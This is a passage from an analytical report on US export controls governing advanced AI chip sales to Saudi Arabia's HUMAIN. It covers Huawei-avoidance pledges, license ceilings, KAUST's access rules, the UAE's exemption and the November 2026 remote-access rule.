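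On November 19, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, hailed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in a joint statement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*. This is probably the White House's memorandum under another name. The State Department said it included supplying advanced semiconductors, developing AI applications, building infrastructure and national capabilities, and expanding investment, according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The list includes no restrictions on China. The two governments may have agreed on some in private, but the published descriptions don't show that they did.

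### What the promises cover

Amin's pledge covers only HUMAIN's own purchases. Telecom operators can still buy Huawei equipment, ministries can still rent Huawei's cloud services, and Aramco can choose its own suppliers. The Saudi government could order all of them to stop, but neither Amin's statement nor the published description of the partnership is such an order. Midha's offer had the same limit, because Alat was only one of PIF's companies.

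HUMAIN could end up with Huawei equipment without buying any. The AI assets that Aramco planned to contribute might include Chinese hardware. A partner may also buy some of the equipment for a shared site, such as the data center campus that HUMAIN agreed to build with the developer AirTrunk in a $3 billion deal signed in October 2025. The ban that Al Majalla describes would cover both cases, because it applies to everything in the data center, whoever paid for it.

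Less than a year after Amin's pledge, HUMAIN commissioned its Arabic model humain-m3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* described it as a breakthrough for Chinese AI abroad. Commissioning Chinese software did not break a promise about Huawei equipment, but it came close to a separate US government concern. In May 2025, BIS had also warned of "potential consequences" if American chips trained or ran Chinese AI models, though this warning was weaker than a ban.

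The pledge also leaves open who may rent the chips. Amin told Martin in September 2026 that HUMAIN had sold all its capacity before deploying it. A month later, the company announced 84 megawatts of new computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An American customer is reassuring up to a point, but if it is a cloud company, someone would have to screen its customers too.

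### Who could check them, and what a breach would cost

Some of these commitments are much easier to verify than others:

| Commitment | Status | Who could check it | Likely cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alat divests from China if asked | Offered, on the record | PIF, and outsiders where the shareholdings are public | American partners and investment |
| KAUST drops ties that endanger its chips | Offered, as GZERO Media reports | KAUST, from its contracts and staff records | Future chips for its researchers |
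| HUMAIN buys nothing from Huawei | Offered, on the record | Auditors with access to its purchasing records | Later export licenses |
| No Chinese equipment in the data centers | Agreed, according to Al Majalla, which gives no source | Inspectors on site, or American companies running it | Later licenses, and penalties if the ban is a license condition |
| No Chinese firms using the chips | Agreed in outline, according to unnamed people in NDTV | HUMAIN, and US officials if they can see customer records | The same, plus a possible breach of the November 2026 rule |

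An inspector can identify a Huawei switch by looking at it, but to find a Chinese company renting the chips, US officials would need ownership records for HUMAIN's customers and a way to learn whom those customers serve. Saudi Arabia might well see that access as intruding on the sovereignty that Al Majalla says it defended.

The penalty for breaking a promise depends heavily on which document contains it. A memorandum of understanding is usually a political commitment, so breaking one mostly damages goodwill. Breaking a condition in an export license violates US law, and the United States can punish the companies involved. The officials who wanted binding provisions in May 2025 therefore had good reason to, even if HUMAIN intended to keep its word.

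BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access gives the promise about Chinese users some legal force, at least for large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives November 19 as the rule's effective date, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that it takes effect in 90 days. The law firm is the more reliable source, though the rule may give some operators extra time.

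HUMAIN's need for more American chips also gives it a reason to comply, but a weaker one if Saudi Arabia can turn to Chinese suppliers instead. Semafor's sources said the kingdom was keeping that option open in 2024. The Ascend guidance makes the option riskier, since a Saudi company that switched to Huawei's AI chips could face American penalties. The guidance would deter Aramco, which has extensive American business to protect, much more than a Saudi company that had already lost access to American technology.

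## The licenses, their known terms and what followed

On November 19, 2025, the day the two governments hailed their AI partnership, the US Commerce Department authorized HUMAIN to buy advanced American chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows HUMAIN and Abu Dhabi's G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance. The statement says BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still settling some details when they announced the approval. It does not list the requirements or mention China or Huawei.

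Only press accounts connect the approval to China. According to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, US officials said strict conditions would stop the technology from reaching China or Huawei. In *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, Bloomberg's Hawkins cites unnamed people who said the wider agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE include terms against diversion to foreign adversaries, but who would not describe the conditions on the chip approvals themselves.

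The government has not disclosed whether HUMAIN's license bars Chinese customers or Chinese equipment, who inspects the sites, or what HUMAIN must report and how often. Hawkins reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" to get chips for its projects in the UAE. HUMAIN's terms are probably at least as strict as those for a large American company, but this is a guess based on one comparison.

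In January 2026, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements. It wanted common standards for physical security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries, so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what they had to build. It also wanted a set period between approval and delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives.

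### How much the approval covers

The ceiling was almost double the 18,000 GB300s that HUMAIN had announced in May. But in November 2025, HUMAIN said it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The approval covers about 6 percent of that number. It covers a larger share of the chips meant for Saudi Arabia, because the 600,000 include chips for data centers in the United States, which need no export license. If half were for Saudi Arabia, for instance, the approval would cover about 12 percent of that half.

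American companies also planned to put chips in the kingdom. Amazon's cloud business would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh, and Elon Musk's xAI would center its Saudi network on a site of more than 500 megawatts. The November approval was for purchases by HUMAIN, so any chips that Amazon or xAI buys for itself would presumably need separate authorization.

The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, a seventh of the 500 megawatts in HUMAIN's original plan with Nvidia. The institute called the sale modest and thought the legal precedent mattered more. By Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's conversion for the GB200, the 35,000-chip ceiling is equivalent to at least 87,500 H100s. That is less than a quarter of their threshold for worrying about a Gulf company reaching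 the frontier of AI development, which was 400,000 within two years.

The unit of the 35,000 ceiling is a little uncertain. The Commerce Department refers to GB300 chips, while investingLive refers to GB300 "servers". Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs, so 35,000 modules would hold 70,000 GPUs. Most accounts treat the ceiling as 35,000 chips, but the unit affects how many more HUMAIN can buy before it needs a new approval.

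### A licensed machine at KAUST

KAUST's Shaheen III supercomputer shows more clearly what a US license can require in Saudi Arabia, because the university publishes some of its access rules. In September 2023, KAUST's facilities director expected the GPU section to start operating in 2024, according to a Tucson conference talk, *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East* (Lee, 2023). The US license requirement for Saudi Arabia took effect ten weeks later.

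KAUST did not take ownership of the GPUs from the manufacturer, HPE, until October 2025. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* says the transfer complied fully with BIS's license conditions and that researchers would get access to the new section in early 2026. The section has 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines a central processor with an H100 GPU. Licensing may explain much of the delay of a year or more, though KAUST gives no reason for it.

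KAUST had already written export controls into the rules for its other machines. In March 2024, it limited those machines to listed fields of civilian research, such as desalination and clean combustion, and banned weapons and intelligence work. It also refused access to anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted people and organizations (KAUST, 2024).

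KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage*, issued in October 2024, covers Shaheen III's conventional processors and a smaller cluster called Ibex. It also explicitly bans military work. Users of Ibex may now do any research that export rules and license conditions permit. If the university's lawyers agree, a committee may also admit an organization on the Unverified List, which is for parties whose legitimacy US officials have not been able to confirm. Project leaders on Shaheen III must report at least every three months on their use of the machine.

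These rules let people from "Tier 3" countries, a US category for computer exports that includes China, use the machines if they pass the screening and avoid the banned work. Any stricter condition in an export license overrides that permission. KAUST therefore screens people by name and purpose and does not exclude all Chinese nationals, at least on these systems.

*Shaheen III GPU*, KAUST's 2026 user guide for the newer GPUs, says access is restricted while researchers travel in China or elsewhere in Country Group D:5. This restriction is based on location, so it does not by itself affect a Chinese researcher working on campus. Anyone off campus must connect through the university's private network and then a virtual desktop with a second identity check. Users who want more than 64 GPUs must justify the request. The guide refers users to a separate policy for the full access rules.

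HUMAIN's conditions could be quite different. KAUST can ask each researcher for a name, an employer and a project, but HUMAIN sells computing power to companies that may have thousands of customers of their own, so BIS could reasonably demand much more information from it about corporate ownership. Washington has, however, approved Shaheen III at KAUST, which has many Chinese students and staff, two years after the AceGPT project caused alarm there.

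### Deliveries and the next orders

Tareq Amin announced HUMAIN's first shipment of Nvidia chips on December 29, 2025, less than six weeks after the approval. In the LinkedIn post, quoted by Saudi Gazette, he said the team would have everything running before the new year. He did not say how many chips had arrived. The speed suggests that BIS and HUMAIN had settled enough of the security requirements for Nvidia to start shipping.

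On August 31, 2026, AMD (2026) announced that systems using its MI355X processors were running in Saudi Arabia and serving HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The American company Cisco supplied the network connecting the processors. HUMAIN rents them out for work ranging from training models to answering users' requests, so remote customers already use them. AMD did not name these customers.

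AMD's announcement also does not name the export license for these systems, although AMD again warns investors that licensing requirements could disrupt its plans. The November 2025 approval most likely covers them. The Commerce Department authorized American semiconductors in general and used the GB300 only as a measure, and investingLive's account of the Wall Street Journal report includes the words "or equivalent systems". If the approval does cover AMD's systems, AMD's and Nvidia's deliveries count toward the same ceiling. BIS could instead have approved AMD's sales separately, since the seller normally applies for the license and BIS does not normally publish individual licenses.

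The next AMD phase will almost certainly need more permission. AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN plan to start installing up to 250 megawatts of AMD's newer MI400 chips in 2027 and hope to reach one gigawatt by 2030. By the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, 250 megawatts would take about 125,000 chips, more than three times the ceiling. The companies will also build this phase through a joint venture, and a license to supply HUMAIN would not automatically cover a different owner.

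The 84 megawatts of capacity that HUMAIN announced with Nvidia in October 2026 would hold about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). HUMAIN planned to start with Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026 and add Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. If the GPUs are spread evenly, the unnamed American customer's 50 megawatts would hold about 16,000 of them.

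The 27,000 GPUs and the 18,000 GB300s that HUMAIN wanted for its first phase total 45,000, which exceeds the ceiling of 35,000 even before adding any AMD chips. The Vera Rubin processors are also more powerful, so each should count as more than one GB300. HUMAIN therefore probably needs another approval to complete the plan in Saudi Arabia, unless the Commerce Department counts two-GPU modules or has already raised the ceiling without announcing it. Chips that go to the kingdom need a license even if the customer is American.

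HUMAIN is already building for far more chips than the known approval allows. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that by September 2026 HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt had started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. By the Middle East Institute's ratio, the full campus would hold about 750,000 chips. Building on this scale makes HUMAIN more dependent on future licenses, because a finished data center without chips earns very little.

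### Easier sales to China and the UAE

While HUMAIN was receiving its first chips, the US government made some direct sales to China easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The government then approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is about 26 times as many chips as HUMAIN's ceiling allows, though they are less powerful than the GB300 and may not all have been delivered.

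Chinese companies can now buy some American chips legally, which weakens the case for treating every American chip in Riyadh as a major risk. They still have a reason to seek GB300s through a third country, because the looser policy covers only less powerful chips. HUMAIN's own license requirement did not change.

BIS's May 31 guidance on buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent did not change it either. HUMAIN has a Saudi parent, so the guidance matters mainly if HUMAIN wants to pass chips to a venture that a Chinese company ultimately controls.

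The UAE got a much better deal in July. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, no longer need licenses for advanced AI chips. Amazon, Apple and xAI also qualify for their operations there. The change moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of trusted partners. It was the first Arab country to receive that status, according to Ata (2026) in *Major US boost for UAE*, so Saudi Arabia did not have it.

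In November, Saudi Arabia apparently still had no exemption like the UAE's. Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule restored license requirements for Country Group D:4, which includes the kingdom. The UAE's G42 can now order chips when it needs them, while HUMAIN must wait for BIS and work within its conditions. The two companies had received identical chip ceilings eight months before the UAE's exemption.

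According to Freifeld, the Commerce Department's stated reasons for the exemption were the UAE's help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, as well as trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. G42 had also agreed to divest from Chinese technology, while HUMAIN had promised only to avoid Huawei equipment. G42's divestment may have made the exemption possible, but the department's reasons do not establish that Saudi Arabia missed out because of its Chinese ties.

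### The November rule on remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a license for large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies, the change that matters most for HUMAIN's business. The requirement took effect on November 19, 2026, exactly a year after HUMAIN's approval. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule it issued.

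The rule followed reports of large-scale evasion in Asia. Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reports that Washington was preparing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip company, over its ties to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia. It also reports an allegation that the company's controlling shareholder is a spy for Beijing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The rule also extends the basic license requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. It exempts American companies in those five countries if the sellers report the transactions. The exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia, which was already under the older requirement.

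HUMAIN now has to know who its customers are, whatever its own license requires. BIS expects operators and chip sellers to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. The rule applies to new services immediately, but a data center that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

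The rule requires a license rather than imposing a ban, and BIS will consider each application individually. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent a large number of HUMAIN's GPUs for product recommendations without a license under this rule. HUMAIN would still have to be confident that the customer was not using them to train an advanced model, which is hard to tell from outside.

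The rule's effect on HUMAIN's work with the Chinese AI company MiniMax depends on who uses the chips. Running MiniMax's published Arabic model for Saudi customers would probably fall outside the rule, because the computing power serves those customers. If HUMAIN gave MiniMax enough GPUs to train a successor, it would probably need a license, even though the model would be for HUMAIN. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and lawyers could disagree about what "for" covers.

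Saudi officials also have a direct interest in HUMAIN's compliance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a downgrade in their export-control status. Such measures could affect Saudi companies that have never bought an AI chip, and would reduce Saudi Arabia's chances of receiving the same treatment as the UAE.

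### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia is also preparing location checks for non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. HUMAIN's rental business fits that description. Nvidia has not given a start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best.

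That is accurate enough to detect that a chip has left Saudi Arabia for China, but not to show which of two data centers in Riyadh holds it. Inspectors would still have to visit to rule out a transfer from HUMAIN to a Chinese operator in the same city.

Members of Congress have proposed laws on location checks and remote access. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad and require sellers to tell BIS about suspected diversion. For HUMAIN, that would make Nvidia's checks a legal requirement and extend them to AMD's processors. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology, which would put the November rule on firmer legal ground. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims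 about earlier data center deployments "contestable", so operators that served Chinese customers before November may well challenge them.
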